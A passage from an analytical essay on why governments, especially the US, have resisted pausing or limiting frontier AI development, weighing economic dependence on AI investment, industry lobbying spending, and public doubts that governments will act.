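The last figure is the most useful, because buying a server made in Taiwan adds to American investment but not to American output. Knightley reduces it slightly, to about a third, because some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board reached nearly the same share for the first quarter using a different method. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), they credited AI with 0.73 percentage points of 2.1% growth, or 35%. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) also describes AI's net contribution in the third quarter as smaller than the investment figures suggest.

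Share prices add to governments' reluctance to act. Knightley estimates that gains in household wealth since ChatGPT's release now support about $144 billion a year of consumer spending, or 0.44% of GDP. This probably overstates AI's effect, because it counts the whole rise in households' financial assets, including gains AI didn't cause. The richest 20% of households own 72% of the wealth, so the people with the most to lose from a fall in technology shares are also the most likely to fund campaigns.

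A pause on training wouldn't remove a third of growth, because companies would still need data centres to serve their existing customers, and the Sanders and Casar bill would let them keep improving smaller models. But investors have paid for much of the current construction because they expected more capable models, and they might cut back sharply. If AI investment had merely stopped growing, first-quarter growth would have been about 1.4% instead of 2.1%.

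Economic dependence could explain Washington's refusal, but it doesn't explain California's position well. The state is home to several leading AI companies and taxes their employees and shareholders, yet its governor has recommended mandatory testing and a power to cap self-improving AI. Britain depends on AI investment much less than the United States does, so its ministers seem to be motivated more by hope of future growth than by fear of losing what they have.

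### What lobbying can explain

AI companies are spending more on lobbying than ever. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) uses federal disclosures to show that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) covers a broader group and reports that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first quarter.

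These figures cover registered federal lobbying on every subject, including chip exports and government contracts. They leave out public relations and election spending, which is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations to political groups before the midterms.

The rise in spending doesn't show that lobbying stopped any law. Members of this Congress have introduced at least 99 AI bills, according to POGO, and companies may be spending more because they see more threats. The clearest evidence of influence comes from particular bills, such as California's SB 53, which lost its audit requirement after opponents objected. In Britain, ministers met the industry and its allies hundreds of times and ControlAI about once.

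Lobbying explains government inaction poorly. The best evidence is from September 2026, when the heads of four leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace and Trump rejected the idea the next day. If the White House simply did what the industry wanted, it would at least have granted the antitrust waiver that Amodei requested.

A weaker version of the explanation still holds, because the industry was divided. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued against centralised control of AI, Nvidia sells the chips, and OpenAI's president has helped fund a network that favours light regulation. Officials could choose which part of the industry to listen to. Anthropic has paid for groups that want stronger safeguards, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The companies are probably better at weakening a bill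 they dislike than at getting a reluctant president to adopt one they want.

### Whether people expect governments to act

Many people who want limits on AI doubt that their government will deliver them. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports on a May YouGov survey of 2,064 adults, in which two-thirds thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure appropriate use. Majorities of Democrats and independents held this view, while Republicans were divided. In Canada, 74% thought no government could regulate AI fast enough.

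Someone with that view may answer a pollster's question and do nothing more. Writing to a legislator takes time, and it feels pointless if the law will come too late. Politicians then hear from few constituents and conclude that the issue doesn't matter. The local votes on data centres fit this account, because residents could stop a project themselves without trusting Congress to do it.

Those votes are equally consistent with low salience, since the same residents also cared about their electricity bills. The CBS question was about the appropriate use of AI, so respondents could have been thinking of deepfakes or job losses. People can also stay quiet because they expect the government to succeed. Republicans were more confident in government policy than Democrats were, and they have not pushed harder for a pause.

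Low expectations may result from inaction as much as they cause it, and they could change quickly, as politicians' views on data centre moratoriums did in 2026.
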